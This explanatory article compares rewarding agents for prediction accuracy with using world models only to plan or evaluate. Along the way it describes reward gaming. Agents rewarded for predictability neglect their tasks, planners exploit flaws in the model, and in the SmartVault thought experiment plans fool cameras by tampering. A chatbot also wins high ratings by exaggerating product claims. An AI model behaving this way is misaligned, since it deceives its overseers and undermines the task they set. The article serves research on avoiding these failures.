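# Prediction error about action outcomes as a training signal for agents, compared with world models used only for planning or evaluation

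## What is an outcome prediction error, and where can it enter training?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by letting it act and rewarding good results. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment, which may be a video game, a simulated kitchen or a computer's command line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which agents act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act.

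An agent can learn to predict what its actions will cause. The outcome prediction error is how far that prediction is from the real outcome, and the designer has to decide what to do with it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested several ways of using one prediction signal to train language-model agents. When the signal was used as a reward, under the standard version of a common training algorithm, agents in a simulated household predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Adding the same signal as an extra training loss did no harm in that household for a model with four billion parameters.

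At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the environment's state it can see, and its policy picks an action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has seen so far, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The environment then changes and returns the next observation. A rollout is one recorded sequence of actions and observations. During a rollout, the agent earns the task reward, a number given for doing what the designer wants, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, called the return.

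The task reward can give an agent very little information. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which an agent has 40 steps to finish a chore such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent gets 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 if it does not. An agent that finds the plate, picks it up and puts it away dirty gets the same 0 as one that never finds it. The observations along the way contain much more information, which is the main reason to train on them.

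A language-model agent's rollout is one long text in which the model's reasoning and commands alternate with the environment's replies. The model reads and writes this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Standard training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. The environment's replies influence the model's next command but give no direct training signal (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026, *ECHO*).

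A world model predicts what an agent will observe after taking a given action in a given situation. Formally, it is a probability distribution p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the history up to step t, aₜ is the action and oₜ₊₁ is the next observation. It differs from a policy, which maps a situation to an action. Even a perfect world model of a kitchen contains no information about whether anyone wants the plate clean. In *Agentic World Models*, Cameron Wolfe describes two designs for language agents: a separate model that only predicts, and a single network that both acts and predicts.

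### Measuring the error

Outcome prediction error measures how far a predicted outcome lies from the observed one. If outcomes are numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the features that a neural network computes from an image, the usual measure is squared error:

‖o − ô‖² = Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)²

Here o is the observed outcome and ô is the predicted one. When the outcome is random, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome, which may be a value that never occurs. If a lamp comes on half the time, with on coded as 1 and off as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25.

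Log loss suits a model that gives a probability to each possible observation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

ℓ = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Log loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The loss is 0 if the model gave the real outcome a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if it gave one half, and 4.605 nats if it gave one per cent. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. For text, the model predicts one token at a time, and the losses are added up over the tokens of the observation and often divided by its length. Machine-learning papers usually call log loss cross-entropy. If a model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, its log loss is its squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another.

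Log loss on text penalises a model for predicting different wording as well as for predicting a different event, so some recent work scores whole predictions in other ways. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that turns the predicted and real observations into vectors (embeddings) and measures the angle between them. Wang had the agent use a short form to predict its location, whether any objects would be visible and the state of the container in front of it, and then checked the form by fixed rules. Both methods score accuracy, so the scores rise as the error falls.

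Part of the error may be impossible to remove. If outcomes follow a true distribution p and the model predicts a distribution q, the expected log loss is

E[ℓ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on how varied the outcomes are. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the extra expected loss from errors in the model's probabilities, and learning can bring it to zero. The remaining loss, H(p), is due to irreducible noise, the randomness in outcomes that learning cannot predict. With n equally likely outcomes, the lowest possible expected loss is ln n.

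Predictability can vary widely within one environment. In ALFWorld, a world model trained by Gao and colleagues made exact predictions for 99.7% of held-out observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for 26% of those that revealed objects the agent had not yet seen. The contents of a closed drawer are already determined before the agent opens it, but if nothing in the agent's history indicates what they are, they add to the loss just as noise would.

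### An example with three options

The comparisons that follow use a small example. An agent chooses one of three places to go, sees one observation there, and collects any task reward. The episode then ends.

| Option | What the agent may observe | Expected task reward | Best achievable log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blank room | one possible observation | 0 | 0 |
| B: workshop | four equally likely observations | 0.2 | ln 4 = 1.386 |
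| C: random screen | sixteen equally likely images | 0 | ln 16 = 2.773 |

The environment draws a new observation at each visit, so the last column shows the average loss of a world model that has learned everything it can. The designer wants the agent to go to the workshop. The workshop's outcomes are harder to predict than the blank room's and easier to predict than the random screen's, so the agent should choose neither the most predictable option nor the least predictable one.

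### Reward prediction error is a different quantity

Readers who know some reinforcement learning or neuroscience will have met another prediction error. Many agents learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return to expect from situation s. Temporal-difference learning corrects this estimate after every step. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the error as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

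where r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then moves V(s) a small way in the direction of δ. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, a negative one that they went worse. This is a reward prediction error. It is a single signed number about expected reward, and it leaves out everything in the observation that has no bearing on reward.

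The review *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* illustrates the difference between reward and state prediction errors with a trip to a coffee shop. Getting a free donut with the morning order produces a positive reward prediction error, and getting decaf by mistake produces a negative one. Finding the shop closed for maintenance produces a state prediction error, the counterpart in neuroscience to an outcome prediction error. Brain imaging gives some support for this distinction. In scans of 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found that state prediction errors were associated with activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors with activity in the ventral striatum, as earlier work had found.

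In the three-option example, the two errors differ sharply at the random screen. An agent that has learned that the screen never gives a reward has a reward prediction error of zero at every visit, but its log loss stays at 2.773 nats however long it watches. Text environments show a similar mismatch between how much an observation changes and how much the change matters. Gao and colleagues note that opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of objects irrelevant to the goal, whereas heating a mug may produce only a brief confirmation but meet a condition the task requires. The size of an outcome prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent's prospects have changed.

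### Where the error can go

Gao and colleagues sort recent methods by what the model predicts, how the method evaluates the prediction, and where the resulting signal enters training. The last of these matters most here, and there are five main possibilities.

The error can train a separate world model. Training changes the world model's parameters to lower the error on recorded transitions and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. This is ordinary supervised learning in which the recorded outcomes serve as labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

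A designer may use such a model only to plan or to evaluate, which keeps prediction error out of the policy's objective. In WMA, a web agent that Gao and colleagues discuss, a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a second model scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out the best candidate. The policy itself stays frozen. An inaccurate world model can lead this agent into bad decisions, but training never rewards it for making its surroundings easier to predict. The method that Gao and colleagues propose doesn't reward this either, although it does use predictions to train the policy. The policy learns from an estimate of how likely success is after each predicted outcome, regardless of whether the prediction was accurate.

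An auxiliary prediction loss trains the agent's own network to predict, alongside its training to act:

L = L_RL + λ · L_pred

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_pred is the prediction loss on recorded observations, and λ is a weight, typically small. Shrivastava and colleagues add this prediction term when training command-line agents, since each command already produces output to learn from. *Model What Matters* (2026) adds the same kind of term but selects which parts of the observations the agent should learn to predict.

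A curiosity reward pays the agent for prediction error, or for something derived from it such as how fast the error is falling:

r = r_task + β · error

Rewarding an agent for prediction error is meant to send it to places that its world model does not yet cover. The best-known weakness of this method is the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent tends to stay near a source of irreducible noise.

An accuracy reward has the opposite sign and pays the agent more as its predictions get better:

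r = r_task − β · error

The dark-room problem is the question of why an agent that minimises surprise would not retreat to a place where nothing happens. How far this worry applies depends on whether the reward covers only the agent's prediction or also its choice of action. In the method that Che and colleagues audit, the model receives an action that has already been carried out and predicts its result, so the reward applies only to the prediction. Wang's agents wrote a prediction and chose an action in the same response, and the reward applied to both.

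### Why a reward changes the choice of action and a loss does not

The policy gradient, the standard recipe for improving a policy directly, makes the difference between a reward and a loss exact. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its return. The goal is to raise J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average return over the rollouts that the policy produces. The probability of one rollout is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

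p(τ; θ) = p(s₁) · Πₖ π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) · T(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

Here π is the policy and T the rule by which the environment responds. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms with π in them depend on θ. The environment's terms therefore disappear when one takes the gradient, which leaves the form that *Reinforcement Learning* derives:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) ]

Each ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return sets how far to move in that direction. In practice, one subtracts a baseline from the return, such as the return the agent already expected, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The return minus the baseline is called the action's advantage, and actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

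Any term in R(τ) therefore multiplies the gradient for actions. If the reward includes −β · error, training makes actions with more predictable results more likely relative to other actions, even when neither kind helps with the task.

By contrast, the gradient of a loss on recorded observations can change only the probability that the network gives to what already happened, because the action and the observation are recorded and fixed by the time training computes −log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ; θ). After an agent visits the random screen, for example, the loss adjusts the probabilities the agent assigns to the sixteen images, but no term in the calculation makes a return visit more or less likely.

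One more line shows what the loss leaves out. The average prediction loss of an agent depends on its parameters in two ways, because they determine both what it predicts and which rollouts it has to predict. By the product rule,

∇E[ℓ(τ; θ)] = E[ ∇ℓ(τ; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(τ; θ) · Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) ]

Gradient descent using E[∇ℓ] makes the agent better at predicting the rollouts it already has, while descent using the other term makes it choose actions that lead to more predictable rollouts. An auxiliary prediction loss uses only E[∇ℓ]. Using −ℓ as a reward for actions introduces the other term, and a curiosity reward introduces it with the opposite sign.

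For a language model, the distinction is only in the weight that multiplies each token's log-probability. In Wolfe's code, the weight for tokens the agent wrote is their rollout's advantage, which may be positive or negative. Tokens the environment wrote get a small positive constant, 0.05 in the example, whether the rollout succeeded or failed.

The prediction loss still affects the policy because the same parameters produce both the predictions and the commands. Shrivastava and colleagues found that λ values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless rollouts whose terminal output was easy to predict. This happened even though the loss did not directly reward that behaviour, so a small λ is part of what makes the method safe.

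### How GRPO scores a rollout

Much of the recent work on language-model agents computes advantages with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the usual setup every token that the agent wrote in rollout i receives this same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. There is no value function to train, which makes GRPO cheaper than methods that need one.

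If two rollouts in a group of sixteen (the size Shrivastava and colleagues used) succeed with reward 1 and the other fourteen fail with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each success then gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for the policy.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose again that all sixteen rollouts fail, but two of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for accurate predictions. The mean and standard deviation are a hundred times smaller than if those two had solved the task, so both rollouts get the same advantage as if they had, about +2.6. Wang traces the collapse of his agents to this effect. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would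 give the two rollouts an advantage of less than 0.01.

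## How do agents use a world model only to plan or to evaluate?

Dr. GRPO weakens the effect of a small accuracy bonus. A designer can also leave prediction error out of the reward entirely and train the world model on recorded transitions. The agent then uses the model's predictions to choose actions or to practise, and developers can use the model to test a finished policy.

In the three-option example, a planner with an accurate world model compares only the expected task rewards, not the log losses, and goes to the workshop.

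### Searching over predicted futures

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching through futures that its model predicts. One part of its network turns the current observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates how valuable a hidden state is and how promising each action looks.

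MuZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. Each pass of the search starts from the current situation and favours actions that have scored well, or that look promising but have rarely been tried. When a pass reaches an action outside the tree, the model predicts the result and estimates its value. The search then averages this estimate into the score of every action along the path. After a set number of passes, MuZero tends to play the action that the search chose most often.

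MuZero's policy learns to imitate its search, which usually selects better actions than the policy's first guess. The model learns to predict rewards, values and the search's choices, but it isn't trained to reproduce the board or the screen. The policy and the model share part of their network, so learning to predict also affects the policy's parameters. But accurate predictions don't add to MuZero's reward, which is the result of the game.

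### Practising inside the model

A world model can also generate experience for a policy to learn from. The idea goes back to Dyna, a design from the early 1990s that *Seer* (2026) describes as integrating real experience with model-based planning. After every real step, a Dyna agent updates its value estimates from what happened and adds the transition to its model. It then picks several situations it has met before, uses the model to predict the outcome of an action in each, and updates its estimates as if those outcomes had happened, so one real step can support many updates.

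In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside an environment simulated by a learned world model, and *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) traces the Dreamer family of agents to that work. The first Dreamer learned its policy and value function entirely from imagined rollouts, and Dreamer 3 handled more than 150 varied tasks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which real rollouts update the world model, which then generates imagined rollouts to train the policy and value function.

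An imagined rollout has to stop after a limited number of steps, so the value function estimates the reward that would have followed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the learning target at step t as

Vₜ^λ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁^λ]

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, zₜ₊₁ the next imagined state and γ the discount factor. When λ is 0, the target relies on the value function after a single imagined step, and when λ is 1, it adds up the predicted rewards until the rollout ends. The formula has no term for how accurate the predictions were.

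*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the latest version, Dreamer 4. The researchers trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play during training. A world model first learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The researchers then added outputs for actions and rewards, and the policy learned to copy the human players. Finally, the policy practised on rollouts that the world model generated from recorded starting points. In this last phase, the world model stayed frozen and only the policy and value outputs changed.

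They tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A fine-tuned vision-language model made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the model gave better results than copying alone, especially for the hardest items. The diamond rate is low, but no earlier agent had found a diamond using only recorded data.

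Dreamer 4 also keeps the agent's task from influencing the predictions. Task information reaches the policy and reward outputs but cannot flow back into the part that predicts the next frame. Hafner and colleagues trained that part on evenly sampled footage, because clips selected for success would have made its predictions too optimistic.

### Language agents that look ahead

A language agent's world model is usually another language model, which predicts observations as text. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the model reads a Python script and predicts that running it will cause an out-of-memory error. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), many agents use such models to predict the result of each candidate action, then carry out the action that scores best, as does WMA, the web agent described earlier.

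*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent whose world model predicts several pages ahead. The policy and the world model are both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the world model learned from pages the agent had visited. At each step, the policy proposes up to three actions. The two models then take turns: the world model predicts the next page, and the policy chooses an action on it. GPT-4o scores each imagined sequence 0 if it is off track, 0.5 if it is on track and 1 if it is complete, and the agent carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

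On 473 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, look-ahead raised the success rate from 42.5% to 46.2% with one predicted step and to 51.4% with two. On 53 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, the rate rose from 22.6% to 28.3% with one step but only to 24.5% with two. The differences here amount to one to three tasks, so they are weak evidence about the best number of steps to predict. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had finished each task, and some of the gain may come from using the same model to pick and grade actions.

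Fang and colleagues also used the world model to train the policy. The world model simulated the web server on tasks that the agent had failed, and the policy learned from the simulated attempts that Llama judged successful. This training added about four percentage points on WebVoyager, where the best version trained only on real pages had reached 38.7% without look-ahead.

Look-ahead is especially useful when an agent cannot undo its actions. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can't make several payments and hope that one is right. The paper's model writes several candidate tool calls, estimates the probability that each will succeed, and sends only the most promising one. On held-out prompts from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the success rate was 84.3% with one candidate and 88.4%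 with 64. Before reinforcement learning, the model predicted success or failure correctly 93.6% of the time, although only 72.8% of its own calls succeeded, so look-ahead can screen out some of the calls that would fail. The method is a hybrid, however, because the acting network also trains on a prediction loss.

### Testing a policy before deployment

Developers can run a policy inside a world model to predict how it will behave. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. The policy responds to the generated video, and people judge whether it completed the task. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

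The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately on familiar tasks. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success rates most. For the strongest policy, new objects lowered success more than new backgrounds did, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates across conditions was 0.86. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so the simulator is better for comparing policies than for estimating how often a policy will succeed.

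The world model also allowed tests that would be dangerous with real people and objects. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on request while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The Gemini Robotics Team then used props to test real robots and found the same behaviour. The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, particularly when the robot was handling small things.

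### Rewarding a separate predictor for accuracy

A reward for accurate predictions can also train a model that never acts. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model a recorded state and action and samples a group of predictions of the next state. It then scores each prediction against the recorded outcome and updates the model with GRPO. Because the action and outcome come from a dataset, the model can raise its reward only by changing its predictions, not by choosing actions whose outcomes are easier to predict.

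Easy cases can dominate the training. In more than 85% of the training examples from text games, the action changed nothing, so Wu and colleagues discarded most of those examples. With a reward designed for the task, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7% on transitions where nothing changed, but only from 24.2% to 33.8% where something did. GPT-4's accuracy on transitions where something changed was 51.6%.

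They then trained a predictor of web pages and put it into an agent modelled on WMA. DeepSeek-V3 proposed the actions and scored the predicted results. They compared two versions of the agent that differed only in the world model. Accuracy training raised the predictor's F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%. This score combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that were predicted. The agent's success rate on the WebArena benchmark rose from 12.1% to 14.3%.

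A video version of the model served as a simulator for testing robot policies. One fully trained policy opened drawers in 81.5% of real trials. The simulator estimated 48.9% before accuracy training and 62.2% after it, while the better of two hand-built simulators estimated 60.1%. The video simulator overestimated an untrained policy's success at closing drawers, which was 18.9% in simulation but zero in real trials.

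### The case for keeping prediction out of the reward

The main advantage of this separation is that the agent's goal remains the task reward. An agent with a bad world model may act badly, but it gains nothing by staying in the blank room.

Engineers can also check the world model by itself, by measuring its error on a fixed set of recorded transitions. A lower error on that set means better predictions. If an agent is rewarded for accurate predictions and also chooses where to go, its average error may fall because it predicts better or because it has moved to places that are easier to predict. A faulty model is easy to replace in an agent that plans as it acts, as the comparison by Wu and colleagues shows. It is harder to replace if the policy was trained inside it, because the policy keeps what it learned from the old model's mistakes.

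### How a plan exploits a wrong model

Suppose the designer's reward in the three-option example is 1 for finding a finished part, and the world model wrongly predicts a 30% chance of finding one in the blank room (A). The model then predicts an expected reward of 0.3 for A and, correctly, 0.2 for B, so the planner goes to the blank room and gets nothing. The model will soon correct the error if it keeps learning from real visits, but if it is frozen or learns only from old recordings, the planner will make the same choice every time.

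*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure formally. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π when the environment follows the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In the example, T is the real environment and T′ is the world model. π goes to the workshop, and π′ goes to the blank room. In T, π has a value of 0.2 and π′ has a value of 0. In T′, π still has a value of 0.2 but π′ has a value of 0.3, so the ranking reverses.

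The paper's first theorem shows that such reversals are almost unavoidable when there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose the policy set contains an open subset, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Then any two transition models are exploitable unless at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy in the set has the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The result still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

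The proof compares which small changes to a policy raise its value in reality and which raise it in the model. If the directions of improvement differ anywhere, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the model and reality rank the original and changed policies in opposite order. If the directions agree everywhere, the model and reality rank all policies the same way. Choosing from a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either, since the paper constructs a finite set for which every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to reality is exploitable.

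The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal could be tiny, and an agent might never encounter it. To deal with size, the paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. Its second theorem gives a planning horizon within which this cannot happen. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after the same state and action. The models are not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

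H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so a hundredfold reduction in δ extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. Because δ depends on the worst-predicted action in any state, one badly modelled action can make it large even if the model is excellent on average. Any horizon longer than H is unsafe for at least one task, although the actual reversals in a particular task may be smaller than the bound allows.

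A planner also tends to act on model errors that make a bad choice look better. Suppose the model's estimate for each of the three places is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low. These errors average zero, yet the planner misses the workshop in three cases out of eight. On average, it predicts a reward of about 0.24 for the place it chooses but receives 0.125.

In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) warns that long imagined rollouts from a learned model can show plausible but physically impossible events, including false signs of success, and that reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards them. Wu and colleagues' video model often showed a successful grasp while the robot's arm was still some distance from the object, which they attribute to training recordings that contained no failed grasps. A policy trained in such a model could learn that it doesn't need to reach the object.

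### Compounding error and objective mismatch

When a model predicts several steps ahead, each prediction becomes the input for the next, and mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 20-step prediction has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. Real models can do worse, because an early mistake may produce a situation unlike any in the training data. In WebEvolver, GPT-4o rated the final world model's pages at 73% for one step ahead, 52% for two and 45% for three. WebEvolver also reports that looking three steps ahead added little to the agent's performance.

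A more accurate model also doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that the likelihood a model assigned to observed next steps did not always correlate with how well an agent using the model performed. They called this problem objective mismatch. The model learns to predict everything in its data, but the agent needs it to be right about the few differences that affect its choice.

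In the three-option example, one model can predict better than another but lead to a worse decision. The model that gives a 30% chance of a finished part in the blank room has a log loss there of −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats. If its other predictions are perfect, its average loss over the three places is 1.51 nats. Another model is right about the blank room and the workshop but spreads its predictions for the screen over 64 images instead of 16. Its average loss is higher, at 1.85 nats, but an agent using it goes to the workshop.

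Web pages have the same problem, because most of a page stays the same after a click. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to reproduce the whole next page can bury the relevant change, and that a model trained to write summaries can leave it out. Its training method instead rewards a model when a judge, using only the model's prediction, can tell the real next page from a page that a different action produced. This improved the ranking of actions and the agent's success on WebArena-Lite compared with standard next-page prediction training.

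*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys remedies for objective mismatch. MuZero's training also avoids modelling irrelevant detail, because it concentrates on rewards and values. But MuZero's hidden states are harder to check against what actually happened, and a model built around one task's rewards is less useful for another task.

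### Plans that only look good to the sensors

Even a perfectly accurate world model can lead to bad plans if people judge those plans by what the sensors will show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a SmartVault, an automated building that guards a diamond. A world model predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner carries out the sequence that this second model rates highest.

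Some action sequences stop the thief, while others might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show the diamond after it has been stolen. If the predicted videos look the same, they get the same rating, and the ratings give the planner no basis for choosing the plan that protects the diamond. Reducing prediction error doesn't help, because the world model already predicts correctly what the camera will show. Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions might even encourage tampering, because a blocked camera is easy to predict. Web agents that score predicted pages have a similar weakness, because their scores depend only on what the page will display.

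Adding more cameras makes tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues consider it an unstable solution because a more capable planner might find a way to fool every camera. They would prefer to ask the world model whether the diamond is still there, since a model that can predict the effect of tampering must in some sense represent the tampering. But people can train its answers only on cases they can check themselves. On those cases, a model that answers from its own representation of the scene gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, and training might produce either.

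### Defences against a wrong model

A common defence is to train several world models on the same data and compare their predictions, which tend to differ most where data are scarce. If one model out of five gives the blank room an expected reward of 0.3 and the others give 0, the average is 0.06 and the planner goes to the workshop. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach et al., 2018) trained policies for simulated robots this way and needed far less real experience than model-free methods. An ensemble gives no protection if all its models make the same error, as they might if none was trained on a failed grasp.

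Pessimistic methods go further and penalize uncertainty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one such method, MOReL, which ends an imagined rollout whenever it enters a region where the model is too uncertain. The policy therefore cannot benefit from what the model predicts beyond that point. MOReL also has a guaranteed limit on how far its policy can fall short of the best one. Dreamer 4 has a milder safeguard, a penalty that keeps its policy close to the behaviour it copied from human players.

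Short horizons limit how much errors can grow. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends dividing long tasks into short segments and replanning after each real observation. WoVR starts its imagined rollouts near the decisive moments of a task, such as when a gripper meets an object, so that the model doesn't have to predict everything leading up to them.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the horizon so far that it needs no world model. At each point in a recorded attempt, a copy of the agent that can read the agent's earlier attempts chooses the next action, and the agent learns to make the same choice without reading them. On 749 software tasks, this raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 17.7% with almost ten times as many attempts.

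Pessimism and short horizons both discourage an agent from trying actions whose outcomes its model cannot yet predict. A pessimistic agent whose recordings never included the workshop would have no reason to go there. Older methods such as R-Max instead assume that unfamiliar actions will bring high rewards until the agent has tried them.

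## Why make predicted consequences part of an agent's reward?

Planning agents use predictions to choose actions but receive no reward for the predictions themselves. Some designers make predicted consequences part of the reward, which can mean two things. The agent can receive an accuracy reward for predicting an outcome correctly, or a desirability reward for choosing an action whose predicted outcome is good.

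Suppose a household robot is about to push a vase off a shelf and predicts that the vase will break. An accuracy reward gives the robot full reward if the vase breaks, while a reward that penalizes predicted side effects discourages the push. In the three-option example, an agent with perfect predictions earns the most accuracy reward in the blank room, where the log loss is 0, and the most desirability reward in the workshop.

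### Feedback on simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated consequences to train a shopping chatbot. Chatbots usually learn from ratings that people give straight after a conversation. A chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution may get a high rating, because the customer finds out only after buying it. In RLHS, a language model acts as the world model and simulates what happens after the customer decides. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot.

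An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, but not whether it has 8K resolution. Even if the world model makes mistakes, the chatbot has no reason to exaggerate as long as those mistakes don't depend on what it said.

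In a test with 200 people, Liang and colleagues then compared two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated outcomes. Right after the conversation, people gave the chatbots almost the same average score, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. These outcomes were easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. Simulating advice whose effects unfold over several stages would need a much better world model.

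RLHS never pays the chatbot for making accurate predictions. The arguments below concern rewards that do.

### More feedback than the task reward provides

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method called RWML because task rewards are sparse and experts have to design them carefully. But every action leads to an observation that the agent can try to predict. If learning to predict these observations also helps the agent act, designers should reward accurate predictions.

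A reward for success or failure provides at most ln 2 (0.693) nats of information per episode, while one visit to the workshop provides 1.386 nats. But a visit to the random screen provides 2.773 nats, none of which helps with any task. The argument therefore depends on its last premise, that learning to predict helps an agent act better.

RWML's other advantage is that it needs no human labels, expert demonstrations or signal of task success. It uses only an existing embedding model to compare predictions with observations. But someone still has to decide which parts of an outcome count. For example, the form Wang used didn't reward an agent for predicting that a plate would come out clean.

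Supporting the last premise requires evidence that agents act better because their predictions are correct. Che and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld by training three copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model. They rewarded the first for predicting the real next observation, the second for matching an observation from a different transition, and the third according to a coin flip. The table shows single-attempt success rates for these copies and the untrained model, with and without a list of the currently available actions.

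| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success with action list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Matching the real observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Matching a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the action list, training with the coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that training on correct targets did. Without the list, the model trained on correct targets did worst of the three trained models. All three kinds of training, with the list, cut the share of steps on which the model's command failed from 63% to between 14% and 20%, and the model spent far less time repeating itself. Correct targets helped a little when the list was available, but most of the improvement didn't depend on learning what actions do. These results come from one fairly small model,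 but they test the premise directly and give it little support.

Even if learning to predict did improve action, designers could train prediction with a loss instead of a reward. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) uses a loss, and makes a similar case for training agents to predict the effects of their actions. One advantage of a reward is that it allows more freedom in scoring, so RWML can credit a prediction that has the right meaning in different words.

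### Separating skill from luck

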